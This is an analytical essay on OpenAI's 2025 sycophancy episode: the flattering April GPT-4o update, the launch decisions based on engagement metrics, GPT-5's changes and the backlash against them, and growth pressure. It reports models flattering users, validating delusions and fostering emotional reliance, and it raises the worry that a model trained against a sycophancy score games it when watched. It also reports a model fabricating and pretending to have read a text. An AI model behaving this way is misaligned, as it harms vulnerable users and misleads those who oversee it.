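The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users seeking help with something harmful. Sycophancy was a danger to people with no bad intentions, such as someone asking whether to act on a foolish plan.

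The A/B tests covered thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and "usage patterns". Like the LM Arena ranking, they were a poor check on this model because they measured the approval OpenAI had just trained it to win. Return rates are a somewhat more independent measure, but flattery can raise those too.

OpenAI could have tested directly for sycophancy. The Times reports that a researcher identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021 and that OpenAI's rival Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Under OpenAI's own Model Spec, its models were not supposed to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman it was concerning that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

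The two accounts differ on how clearly the experts had identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some testers said the model felt slightly off and some were more worried about a change in its tone and style. The Times describes a team that had identified excessive validation and had a Slack channel about sycophancy. If the Times is right, the people who approved HH had a fairly exact warning available, more than the vague unease they overrode in OpenAI's account.

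Both versions could be accurate. OpenAI acknowledged that staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the channel may have been about the model in general, and the formal review of HH may never have included its messages. The Times gives no date for the channel, although the order of its account implies that it existed before the release. The messages would probably resolve the question, but they are not public.

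The two accounts agree about the decision to launch. OpenAI said it had to choose whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" when the evaluations and A/B results were good. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that "performance metrics won out over vibes". Turley was overseeing the update, but neither account names who gave final approval, a gap that Georgetown Law also pointed out.

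The Times adds, citing the four employees, that the performance metrics included whether users came back daily. OpenAI did not mention return rates in either post-mortem, but "usage patterns" very likely included them, so the claim fits OpenAI's own description of its tests. The claim matters because the post-mortems alone suggest that OpenAI misjudged only how much people liked the model.

### How far this shows a growth motive

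The HH episode is good evidence that a measure of how often users came back helped determine which model the public got, but it is weaker evidence of why OpenAI cared about that measure.

A company that wanted only to give good answers might have made the same choice. Reactions from thousands of users look like better evidence than the impressions of a few specialists, who might dislike a style that other people enjoy. Jang said some users found the chatty, emoji-filled personality creative and even inspiring, especially for brainstorming and design. Users also preferred HH's answers, so OpenAI might have chosen it even if nobody had counted return visits.

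The growth explanation and the quality explanation predict different decisions when a model has good usage figures but other evidence that it is bad. OpenAI faced such a decision when testers objected to the update, and it went with the figures. This supports the growth explanation a little, but many product teams sincerely trust an experiment over a hunch.

When users complained after the release, OpenAI reconsidered and withdrew HH, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it would accept any amount of flattery in exchange for users. The withdrawal would be stronger evidence against that idea if people were still returning to HH at a higher rate at the time. OpenAI said that it spent the weekend monitoring early usage and user feedback, but it has not disclosed what happened to usage. Widespread mockery might also have driven people to other chatbots, so even a company that cared only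 about growth could have decided to withdraw HH.

OpenAI's decision to keep GG fits less well with its claim to put usefulness first, at least if usefulness includes honest advice. The company left hundreds of millions of people with a model that its chief executive considered too sycophantic. It reportedly did so to preserve gains in maths, science and coding, which were also useful to people, so it was trading one kind of usefulness for another. Keeping GG may also have suited OpenAI commercially, since the Journal reported that insiders credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily active users, but none of the reports gives this as the reason.

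Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who concluded that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement". He wrote this in the spring, months before the Times reported on return rates, and it turned out to be a fairly good guess about the A/B tests. It is still an inference about the training, because OpenAI reported a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but none based on return visits.

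The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a retelling of the Times story, states that management approved HH "to prioritize engagement metrics". The original more cautiously refers to "performance metrics", which could include the preference scores and the offline evaluations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not claim to know what the people who approved HH wanted to achieve.

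### The spring Code Orange and the promised changes

OpenAI reportedly declared a Code Orange over sycophancy in the spring of 2025, separate from the October alert that came with the daily-user goal. The spring alert is evidence that OpenAI treated flattery as urgent, but only the October one points to pressure for growth. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention only the October alert, so people who know the story only from the Times may not realise there were two.

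The company also promised to change how it launches models. Most importantly, it would treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a release even when A/B results looked good. It would give expert spot checks more weight, test for sycophancy before release, improve its A/B tests and check more carefully whether models follow the Model Spec. In some cases it would let volunteers try a model early, in an "alpha" phase. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

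In late July, Georgetown Law complained that OpenAI had not published any technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone independent to verify them. Eight days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for its next main model, provided some figures. OpenAI had scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

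OpenAI therefore kept its promise to test for sycophancy, at least for GPT-5, and added the measure to A/B tests, where it had been missing in April. The figures, however, are the company's own. A model trained against a sycophancy score may also learn to satisfy the score without becoming more honest. Adler had warned in the spring that a model might learn to avoid sycophancy only "when it'll be obvious". *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a LessWrong forum post, welcomes the reduction in sycophancy but raises the same worry about the longer term.

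OpenAI was slower to test for emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It admitted in May that its research on this was not yet part of its release process. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, its tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with signs of delusion or mania still did not exist when it launched the 15 August version of its default model. When OpenAI ran them later, that version gave acceptable answers in 51% of the emotional-reliance cases and 27% of the mental-health cases. The October version scored 98% and 93%. OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the low scores exaggerate how often ordinary conversations went wrong.

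OpenAI made both tests part of its standard pre-release review with GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.3 Instant in 2026, it added simulated multi-turn conversations, which can catch a model that starts sensibly and gives in later. For GPT-5.5 Instant, it also looked for signs of emotional reliance during its experiments with real users. These checks improve on the A/B tests that HH passed, which did not measure whether a model was bad for the people who liked it.

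OpenAI's record on communication is mixed. It now announces some very small changes, such as a revision of GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality in January 2026. In June 2025, its announcements of a new reasoning model and a voice mode upgrade included sections on limitations. Later entries in the release notes have no such sections, even though many describe the kind of incremental update that OpenAI's promise covered. There is also no mention of an alpha phase in the notes, though OpenAI had promised one only "in some cases".

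Outside researchers have a practical reason to want better announcements, because an audit quickly loses its value if the model can change without the auditors knowing. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots in 20-turn conversations, found that behaviour reversed completely when the researchers retested the same API endpoint (a connection that software developers use to reach a model) two months later. This does not clearly break OpenAI's promise, which was about models in ChatGPT.

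OpenAI also promised in its first post-mortem to give more weight to "long-term user satisfaction", but did not explain how it would measure that. It might survey users, or ask them weeks later whether they were glad they had followed the chatbot's advice. If it used return visits instead, HH had already done well on that measure.

The promise to block launches is the hardest to check, because a company that holds back a model doesn't have to tell anyone. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, when automated monitoring detected more flagged content. It acted within a week, but the model had already been released. OpenAI later released GPT-5.1 Instant although it did slightly worse than its October predecessor on the offline mental-health test. A slightly worse score on such a test was evidently not enough to stop the release, though the release may have been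 reasonable, since the model still did better than the August one.

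## August 2025: a public statement on usefulness, a less agreeable model and complaints that it was cold

On 4 August 2025, three days before it released GPT-5, OpenAI told users in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that its goal "isn't to hold your attention". It said it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. From that day, ChatGPT suggested taking a break during long sessions.

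OpenAI said it does watch whether people return "daily, weekly, or monthly", because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. The company wrote that people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more for them and will decide to subscribe "for the long haul".

The phrase "care more" only ranks the measures, so OpenAI could still have been tracking time spent. The post did not mention a target for daily users. It also did not say whether return rates help decide which version of a model to release, as they reportedly had in April, or how OpenAI would find out whether people had done what they came for, which is much harder to count than visits. OpenAI could have written every sentence honestly while having a daily-user goal, though people disputed in 2026 whether the post gave a fair impression.

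Letting people spend less time in ChatGPT also doesn't reduce daily active users, since someone who takes a break has already been counted that day. The post gives one example of usefulness that could lower the count, though. OpenAI wrote that its new agent could book a doctor's appointment or summarise an inbox without the user being in the app. Depending on how OpenAI defines an active user, people who delegated enough of these tasks might be counted on fewer days while getting more out of ChatGPT.

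OpenAI said that after the April update it had changed how it used feedback. It was also trying to measure usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". But in the post it still treated return visits as a sign of usefulness. According to the Times's sources, users had also come back more often to HH, the version that OpenAI withdrew for flattery, so return visits had misled the company in the same way as approval.

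Altman soon described how this sign could fail. Fast Company quotes him as saying it would be bad if users thought they felt better after talking to ChatGPT but were "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being". These users would presumably keep coming back even though ChatGPT was making them worse off in the long term.

For most people, returning probably means that the product is useful. In an interview recorded just before GPT-5's launch, Turley told Lenny's Newsletter that ChatGPT's retention curve "smiles", meaning that some people leave, then come back months later and use it more. New abilities or a friend's recommendation seem more likely explanations than flattery, since a chatbot can't flatter someone who isn't using it.

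### What OpenAI changed in GPT-5

GPT-5, released on 7 August, combined a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes it as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, with fewer unnecessary emojis and subtler follow-ups, and says that talking to it should feel like chatting with a helpful friend who has a doctorate.

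To reduce sycophancy, OpenAI collected examples that would normally lead a model to agree too much and trained GPT-5 not to. It also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. In an offline test with prompts chosen to provoke flattery, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%, according to OpenAI's launch post. The reasoning model did slightly better than the main one, scoring 0.040 against 0.052 in the OpenAI system card, where lower is better.

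The baseline was the latest GPT-4o, which was apparently still GG, the March version that OpenAI had restored in April. If so, the model that hundreds of millions of people used all summer gave flattering answers to about one in seven prompts that invited flattery.

The offline score fell by 64%. Sycophancy fell by slightly more in the early A/B tests, which used a random sample of real answers, so the improvement extended beyond the test prompts. GPT-5 may still have learned the quirks of the scoring system, because OpenAI does not report using a different one for the A/B tests. OpenAI also did not publish how common sycophancy was in real traffic before the change, so the 75% fall among paying users could be from 20% of answers or from 2%.

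OpenAI acknowledged in the launch post that reducing sycophancy "can come with reductions in user satisfaction". It said it had cut sycophancy while also delivering "other measurable gains", which it did not name. OpenAI must have been able to compare how often people in the A/B tests returned to each model, since it reportedly did so with HH, but it published only the sycophancy results. That comparison would be the best evidence of whether OpenAI expected to lose daily users by making ChatGPT less agreeable.

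OpenAI also kept using user reactions in the new system. It continuously trained the router on when users switched models and how often they preferred its responses, as well as on measured correctness.

Outside experts generally thought GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models in October. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to a particular condition, such as depression or an eating disorder, rather than a generic suggestion to call a crisis line. But she said it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable.

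The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on its 2024 study of heavy use also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated mental health crises, but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. This weakness is awkward for a company that treats return visits as a sign of usefulness, because these users return despite wishing they didn't.

The Stanford comparison may not apply to the August model, because the psychiatrists may have tested a later version that OpenAI launched on 3 October to improve the default model's handling of distress. The version of 15 August did badly on mental-health tests that OpenAI ran later. The model that people found cold in August may therefore have been considerably less safe than the one Vasan praised.

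### Four kinds of complaint

The best-known complaint was that GPT-5 lacked warmth. When Altman asked Reddit users whether they agreed that it wrote better than earlier models, several said that it was "sterile" and that it answered "briefly and dryly", according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says GPT‑5 rollout was botched* repeats the phrase "corporate zombie".

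Other users missed a particular companion. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English comments on the switch, quotes a Japanese user who had felt the old model was like a friend and "cried all morning". *LLM Spirals of Delusion* recounts complaints from some users that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and could not follow the private language they had built up with GPT-4o. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found grief that resembled bereavement in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Some members had tried to transfer their companion to GPT-5, but not all succeeded.

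A third group objected to how OpenAI made the change. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and four other models at once for anyone signed in to ChatGPT. People who had spent months learning one model's quirks and building their work around them lost that model without notice. One called this "a huge blow to business" in a post quoted by *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). Some objected to a company making the choice for them, and would have minded even if they had liked GPT-5.

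Many complaints had nothing to do with tone. Altman admitted that problems during the rollout had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" than it was. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, traced much of the anger to the router and the loss of favourite models. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, paraphrases a user who had relied on GPT-4o for sharp criticism of fiction. The user complained that GPT-5 made things up twice in one session and pretended to have read a story it clearly hadn't.

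The four kinds overlapped, but a blind test can separate some of them. Surge AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations without knowing which model they were talking to. They slightly preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5. These evaluators had not lost a companion or a workflow, so attachment and resentment can't explain their preference. Something about GPT-5's answers must have been less appealing. But the preference was much weaker than the anger online, which suggests that much of the anger came from the loss itself.

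Users may also have misidentified what they missed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which describes itself as the first known published study to measure whether GPT-4o's successors were colder, found that empathy had not changed. But a clinical rating of empathy may not capture what users meant by warmth, which for many included emojis, enthusiasm and being told that they were right.

### How many people were affected

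OpenAI has not published how many users disliked GPT-5. Platformer, a technology newsletter, called the reaction the largest user backlash in the company's history, but that describes how loudly users complained rather than how many did. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* mentions a study of more than 40,000 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o between August and October. Even if each post came from a different person, those people would make up about 0.006% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users.

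Protest posts can show what kinds of objection ChatGPT's users had but not how common each was, because the people who write them choose to post, care more than most users, and write where others are already angry. Even among the protesters, attachment was less universal than the coverage implied. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of a relationship with the model in 27%, of dependence on it for work in 13%, and of both in 6%, which leaves about two thirds with neither. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) used a larger collection of some 57,400 posts that researchers could classify. It found that about 15% were about experiences with GPT-4o and a similar share were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it.

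Altman's estimates are also hard to use. At a dinner with reporters on 14 August, he said that "a very small percentage" of people had parasocial relationships with a model, meaning one-sided bonds like a fan's with a celebrity. *Sam Altman, over bread rolls, explores life after GPT-5* reports that he put unhealthy relationships at less than 1% of users and adds that this could still be tens of millions of people, but 1% of 700 million users is 7 million. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations and found potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million people if there were 800 million users.

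None of these figures counts people who found GPT-5 less pleasant, some of whom may have preferred GPT-4o without being attached to it or posting about it. OpenAI later said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day in early 2026, but by then free users had been unable to choose it for months. Turley told the Verge that most people use only the default model and don't spend time on Reddit or Twitter. Those users may have been content, or may not have known why ChatGPT sounded different, and some may have used it a little less.

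### OpenAI's response

Altman reversed part of the decision within days. Engadget reported that he announced on X that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could choose GPT-4o again. He conceded that OpenAI had underestimated how much the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them, and said the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep older models. OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*, an extract from the Verge's report of the dinner, credits Altman personally with the decision to bring GPT-4o back quickly.

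On Tuesday 12 August he extended the option to all paying users and promised a warmer GPT-5 that would not be "as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". Turley told Heath that day, in *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, that failing to keep GPT-4o available for a while was "a miss". He said OpenAI had removed it to spare people a confusing choice of models, not to save money. He promised that if the company ever retired it, users would get advance notice, as business customers and developers already did.

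The warmer GPT-5 arrived two days later, about an hour before the dinner. At the dinner, Turley said the original had been "very to the point", which he liked, but that many people liked ChatGPT to check in with them. He wanted responses to be warmer without reinforcing harmful behaviour. SQ Magazine describes the change as small phrases such as "Good question" or "Great start", and reports that OpenAI's tests found no increase in sycophancy. Such phrases are still mild flattery if the model uses them regardless of the quality of the question.

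This update may be the 15 August version, for which OpenAI published weak results on distress and emotional reliance in October. The dates fit, but OpenAI has not released comparable scores for the launch version, so there is no way to tell whether the added warmth made the results worse.

OpenAI released the first personality settings with GPT-5 itself, before the complaints, although such settings are sometimes listed among its concessions. All users could choose between Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, and OpenAI said that each met its internal standard on sycophancy. Listener, the "thoughtful and supportive" option, was presumably the closest to what people were asking for, but the complaints continued, perhaps because few had found it or because people wanted the model they knew rather than just a supportive one.

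### Whether OpenAI gave up engagement

GPT-5 is the best evidence from 2025 against the view that OpenAI cared only about daily user numbers. OpenAI rewarded the model for avoiding flattery, knowing this could make users less satisfied. It then withdrew GPT-4o, which insiders reportedly credited with large jumps in daily users.

It is less clear that OpenAI thought it was making a sacrifice. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* reports that the company had assumed nearly everyone would be happy to get a better model. GPT-5 was faster, made fewer mistakes, and gave free users their first experience of a reasoning model. Managers could reasonably have expected these improvements to attract more users than a drier tone would drive away. If they did, they accepted some risk to engagement for the sake of honesty, which deserves credit, but they did not knowingly choose to have fewer users.

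Executives said that usage had gone up. Turley told Heath this on 12 August, and Altman said at the dinner that ChatGPT was "hitting a new high of users every day". Altman also said that traffic from outside developers' software had doubled in 48 hours, but that doesn't measure how many people used ChatGPT. The record highs are weak evidence about the effect of GPT-5's tone, because ChatGPT was already growing quickly. Willison (2025) quotes Turley's announcement on 4 August that it was about to reach 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March. Growth at that rate, about 2% a week, would regularly produce new records even if GPT-5 had made existing users slightly less likely to return. The publicity around the launch would have helped too. Friar reportedly told investors that time spent had declined slightly, which is compatible with a rising number of users.

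Within a week of the launch, OpenAI responded to complaints on Reddit and X by restoring GPT-4o and changing the tone of another model. That was faster than it had acted on the signs of trouble with GPT-4o that spring. If the executives were right that total usage was rising, a falling user count can't have been the reason. OpenAI may have feared cancellations, since it gave GPT-4o back only to paying users, but it has not published how many subscribers left or threatened to.

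A company with no interest in growth might also have apologised and restored GPT-4o, which customers relied on and had built work around. There is also a reasonable argument, which some OpenAI staff had made about Replika in 2020, that adults should be free to choose. The warmer default is only modest evidence of growth pressure, because OpenAI said it had checked the change for sycophancy, and free users did not get GPT-4o back.

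The return of GPT-4o is harder to reconcile with the statement of 4 August. In that post, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and proposed asking whether "someone we love" could safely turn to ChatGPT for support. Eight days later, it was offering the same model as an option to every paying user. The users most attached to GPT-4o were the most likely to choose it, and Altman had said that their usage would help decide how long it stayed available.

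## October 2025: the goal of 5% more daily users

Hill and Valentino-DeVries directly quote only the part of Nick Turley's Code Orange message about competitive pressure. They paraphrase the rest, including his statement that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The goal of 5% more daily active users was in the memo the message linked to.

The paraphrase about the safer version is the only reported link between the alert and ChatGPT's behaviour, so its wording matters. "Safer" may be Turley's word, or the reporters may have supplied it, since they use almost the same phrase earlier in the article for the model that users found cold. Turley may have been telling the whole company about a trade-off, in which safety work had made ChatGPT less appealing. But if he wrote only that GPT-5 wasn't connecting, he could have meant its curt style, its messy launch or its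 refusals of harmless requests. According to Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), users who put questions to Altman that autumn seemed more upset about refusals than about safety.

The Wall Street Journal separately reported that executives pushed staff to speed up ChatGPT's growth, which supports the account of growth pressure but not the 5% figure. Platformer repeats the figure and attributes the memo to Turley, but the Times names no author for it. Platformer may have confused the message with the memo linked in it.

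The baseline for the 5% increase remains unknown, and nobody has reported whether OpenAI reached the goal. The memo's other goals are also unreported, and they could change how worrying this one is. A target for daily users would be much less worrying alongside a limit on sycophancy than alongside a target for longer conversations.

No report describes an instruction in October to change a model. Employees who read that the model wasn't connecting with users and that daily users should rise could easily have linked the two, but they could also have responded by making the app faster or adding features.

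### Pressure from investors and from Google

Investors had recently valued OpenAI at $500 billion, about 38 times its annualised revenue. That revenue was $13 billion in August, according to *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), a review of usage data by the research group Epoch AI. According to Platformer, OpenAI had promised to spend more than a trillion dollars on infrastructure long before the demand for it would arrive. At the upper figure of $1.4 trillion, these commitments were more than 100 times annual revenue.

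OpenAI was counting on a much larger audience to help pay for this. Epoch AI calculates that individual subscriptions brought in at least 70% of revenue in July. BGR's *ChatGPT Will Support Adult Content In December*, citing The Information, reports that 35 million people, about 5% of users, paid for ChatGPT that month. OpenAI expected at least 220 million subscribers among 2.6 billion weekly users by 2030. Most of this roughly sixfold increase in subscribers would come from nearly quadrupling the number of users, and the rest from persuading a larger share of them to pay.

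On 14 October, Edwards (2025) reported in *OpenAI's 'flatlining' subs in Europe* that spending on ChatGPT subscriptions had been flat in the major European markets for four months, according to Deutsche Bank data.

Advertising would give OpenAI another reason to want daily visits, because a free user who sees ads brings in more money with every visit, while a subscriber does not. By October, according to the article that Parekh quotes, Altman was calling ads "somewhat distasteful but not a nonstarter". Two employees said that Fidji Simo, the chief executive of applications, had told a companywide meeting that OpenAI was looking at advertising and how it could benefit users.

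Meanwhile, Google was catching up. Its chatbot Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, a rise of 44%. ChatGPT was still larger. In a poll by Epoch AI and Blue Rose Research, about 35% of registered American voters had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used Gemini. The Times does not report which rivals Turley had in mind, but Google is the obvious candidate.

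### Was ChatGPT's use slowing?

OpenAI's weekly user total grew steadily from the end of March to early December, by 11 or 12 million a week. The weekly growth rate fell from nearly 2% to about 1.3%, as it does for any product that keeps adding the same number of people.

Grant's *ChatGPT hits a soft patch* analyses less favourable outside estimates of daily use. They come from Apptopia, which estimates app use partly from a panel of more than 15 million people. In these estimates, ChatGPT's worldwide daily users stopped growing in early September, after two years of strong growth, and had fallen slightly since 10 September. People also spent less time in the app per day and opened it less often.

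Apptopia's *ChatGPT slowdown; maybe they should have deployed a Vibe Nano Banana?* (2025) reports that average use in the United States peaked at 28 minutes a day on 30 July and had fallen 27%, to 20.5 minutes, by late October. Among Gen Z users, it fell from 31 minutes to 18.

| Measure of ChatGPT's use | Source | Period in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | OpenAI's announcements | early August to early December | 700 million to about 900 million |
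| Daily app users, worldwide | Grant | from 10 September | slightly lower |
| Minutes a day in the app, United States | Apptopia | 30 July to late October | 28 to 20.5 |
| Minutes a day in the app | Epoch AI | March to November | up about 6%, to 17 |
| Monthly users | Epoch AI | August to November | up 5% |

The weekly and daily figures can both be right. If OpenAI kept adding 11 or 12 million weekly users a week, the total grew by about 10% during the seven weeks of Apptopia's plateau. If the daily count stayed flat, the average weekly user would have been active on nearly a tenth fewer days. OpenAI would have been gaining weekly users faster than daily users, and a company in that position might well set a goal for daily users even though its public figures looked excellent.

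This calculation combines an estimate for the app with a total that includes the website. People might have moved from one to the other, but Epoch AI cites Similarweb data showing that visits to ChatGPT's website had also been essentially flat since September. The stronger objection is that Friar wrote in January 2026 that daily and weekly users both continued to reach record highs. Daily users could still have been flat in the autumn and started rising again in November, but her statement makes a long decline unlikely.

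The fall in minutes looks steep partly because Apptopia measured it from the summer's peak day. Epoch AI measured from March and found a small increase. If the two sets of estimates are comparable, time in the app was unusually high in July and then fell back to roughly its spring level.

OpenAI admitted only the slight decline that Friar described to investors, and TBPN Digest reports that she first disputed the outside data. BGR relays a similar admission from The Information, so two newsrooms reported it. A slight decline is hard to reconcile with a 27% drop, unless the fall was much worse in the United States than elsewhere or Friar was comparing different dates.

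### Tone, competition and the calendar

Turley reportedly blamed the model as well as the competition. Platformer goes further, stating that making ChatGPT less sycophantic had reduced engagement. It names no source for this, and its author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

The figures for time spent fit this explanation fairly well, since they peaked eight days before OpenAI released GPT-5 and fell afterwards. But OpenAI also restricted some content in early August and began suggesting breaks during long sessions, and either change could have shortened conversations even if the model had kept its old tone. Friar reportedly linked the decline to the restrictions.

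GPT-5's tone explains the daily user count less well. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o for free users on 7 August, but daily users kept growing for about another month, according to Apptopia's data. Perhaps disappointed users took a few weeks to leave, or new users initially made up for those who left. The stall in European subscriptions is even harder to attribute to GPT-5's tone, because it began around June, when GPT-4o was still the default.

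Competition fits the timing of the slowdown better. Apptopia notes that Gemini's use soared from the end of August with Nano Banana, Google's image-editing tool, just before ChatGPT's daily user count flattened. Epoch AI reports that Gemini's monthly users increased by about 30% between August and November, compared with 5% for ChatGPT. Muppidi's *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* cites data from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that visits to Gemini's website doubled over the same months, while visits to ChatGPT's rose about 1%.

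These figures show that Gemini was growing faster, but not that it was taking ChatGPT's users, since many people use both. There is little evidence that people were switching. Grant found that the share of ChatGPT users who also used Perplexity, an AI search service, had doubled since July but was still small. Later reporting gives more support to competition as an explanation. Ynetnews' *OpenAI misses growth targets as costs soar ahead of planned IPO* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on people familiar with the matter, that ChatGPT's growth slowed significantly towards the end of 2025, partly because of competition. The same people said existing users were leaving at a high rate.

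ChatGPT's use had stalled before. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Quietly Releases Web Crawler*, reported two months of falling web use in the summer of 2023, and Grant notes that daily users were flat from mid-December 2024 to mid-January 2025. Both periods coincided with holidays, when fewer people have essays or reports to write. The 2025 plateau began in September, as schools and offices got busy again, so seasonality should have increased daily use. Seasonality explains the fall in minutes better than it explains the plateau, because young people with free time in July may have chatted for longer.

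Growth in rich countries may also have been getting harder for OpenAI. By mid-2025, 30% of internet users there used ChatGPT every week. Epoch AI reports that the share of American registered voters who used AI tools at least once or twice a week rose only from 36.5% in early summer to 38.9% in November. ChatGPT's daily users in India, by contrast, had grown sevenfold in a year. Epoch cautions that some of the apparent slowdown in ChatGPT's growth may be noise.

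On this evidence, competition and saturation explain the flat daily count at least as well as the model's tone does. The drop in time spent probably has more to do with OpenAI's August changes, though nobody outside the company can separate the effects of the new model from those of the new restrictions. OpenAI could have separated them with an A/B test.

Even if Turley misjudged the cause, his diagnosis could still affect the product, because a company that believes its model's manner is driving users away has a reason to change it. OpenAI also seems to have had fewer other ways to increase usage than before. In December 2025, The Information published "How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT", by Stephanie Palazzolo, Sri Muppidi and Amir Efrati. One employee told them that in earlier years usage had surged after every big upgrade to the underlying AI. Several employees said that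 during 2025, improvements in the AI's intelligence no longer seemed to matter to most ChatGPT users.

This fits what people use chatbots for. In Epoch AI's poll, 58% of recent AI users had looked up information, 32% had used it for help with writing and 18% for technical tasks. A model that is better at advanced mathematics gives them little reason to come back more often. If smarter models no longer increased usage, OpenAI had to look to speed, new features, price or personality. Users' most memorable complaints had been about personality, which OpenAI could change through post-training.

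### Former Meta staff and the claim about post-training

Some employees told The Information they thought growth had already begun to influence post-training. The article came out no later than 26 October, so they were probably describing something that began before the Code Orange. If they were right, the 5% goal added to existing pressure in the research team.

The Decoder's summary contains a weaker and a stronger version of the claim. It mentions "signs" that engagement metrics were beginning to have an influence, then immediately says they were "reportedly taking precedence" during post-training, even though research was supposed to be separate from the rest of the company. A metric that takes precedence outranks other aims, such as honesty, while one that is beginning to have an influence might only decide between similar models.

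The weaker version is safer to rely on. The Decoder also reports that the culture shift played a role in Mira Murati's departure, but the passage Parekh quotes from the original article mentions only her objection to the emphasis on user numbers. The Decoder's account of the April update was similarly stronger than the Times story it was based on.

The long excerpts in Parekh do not include the post-training claim, and the OpenAI reply in them is about hiring. The Decoder gives no reply from the company either, but reports that some employees pushed back against the tactics. Without the original wording, it is unclear whether "engagement metrics" meant return visits, thumbs-up ratings or something else. The claim would be new and serious if it meant that researchers were rewarding models for bringing people back daily, but it would add little if it meant ratings, which OpenAI had openly used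 as a reward since at least April.

OpenAI separated research from product, with Mark Chen running research and Turley running ChatGPT. But the Code Orange alert went to every employee, including researchers, so it was at least one way a product goal could reach the people who train models.

The rest of the article is better sourced, but less relevant to how ChatGPT behaves. Former Meta staff made up about a fifth of OpenAI, including its marketing chief, head of recruiting and chief technology officer of applications. They had their own Slack channel, according to The Information. Simo, a former head of Facebook, told employees at her first all-hands meeting that she wanted to do things differently at OpenAI, but some employees were not reassured.

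In companywide meetings and on Slack, some employees questioned the release of Sora, OpenAI's social app for AI-generated videos, and doubted that the company could moderate it. Altman conceded on Slack that Sora didn't necessarily bring the company closer to superintelligence, but argued that people would still want fun, lighthearted content.

The number of former Meta employees does not explain the daily-user goal very well, because OpenAI would probably have had user targets in 2025 without them. Turley, who started the Code Orange, was already pressing for usage figures in early 2023. Parekh's excerpts describe avoiding big-company hires as nearly impossible, since few other companies have people who know how to run a product for hundreds of millions of users. However, the staff survey about becoming like Meta shows that some employees were uneasy well before October.

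### Altman's post of 14 October

On 14 October, Altman wrote on X that a new version of ChatGPT would arrive in a few weeks, with a personality "more like what people liked about 4o" (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*, 2025). He said it could use lots of emojis or act like a friend, but "only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing" (PinkNews, *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss*, 2025).

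Altman also promised erotica for verified adults around December. That promise dominated the coverage, and on Wednesday he said it "was meant to be just one example" of giving adults more freedom, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* (2025).

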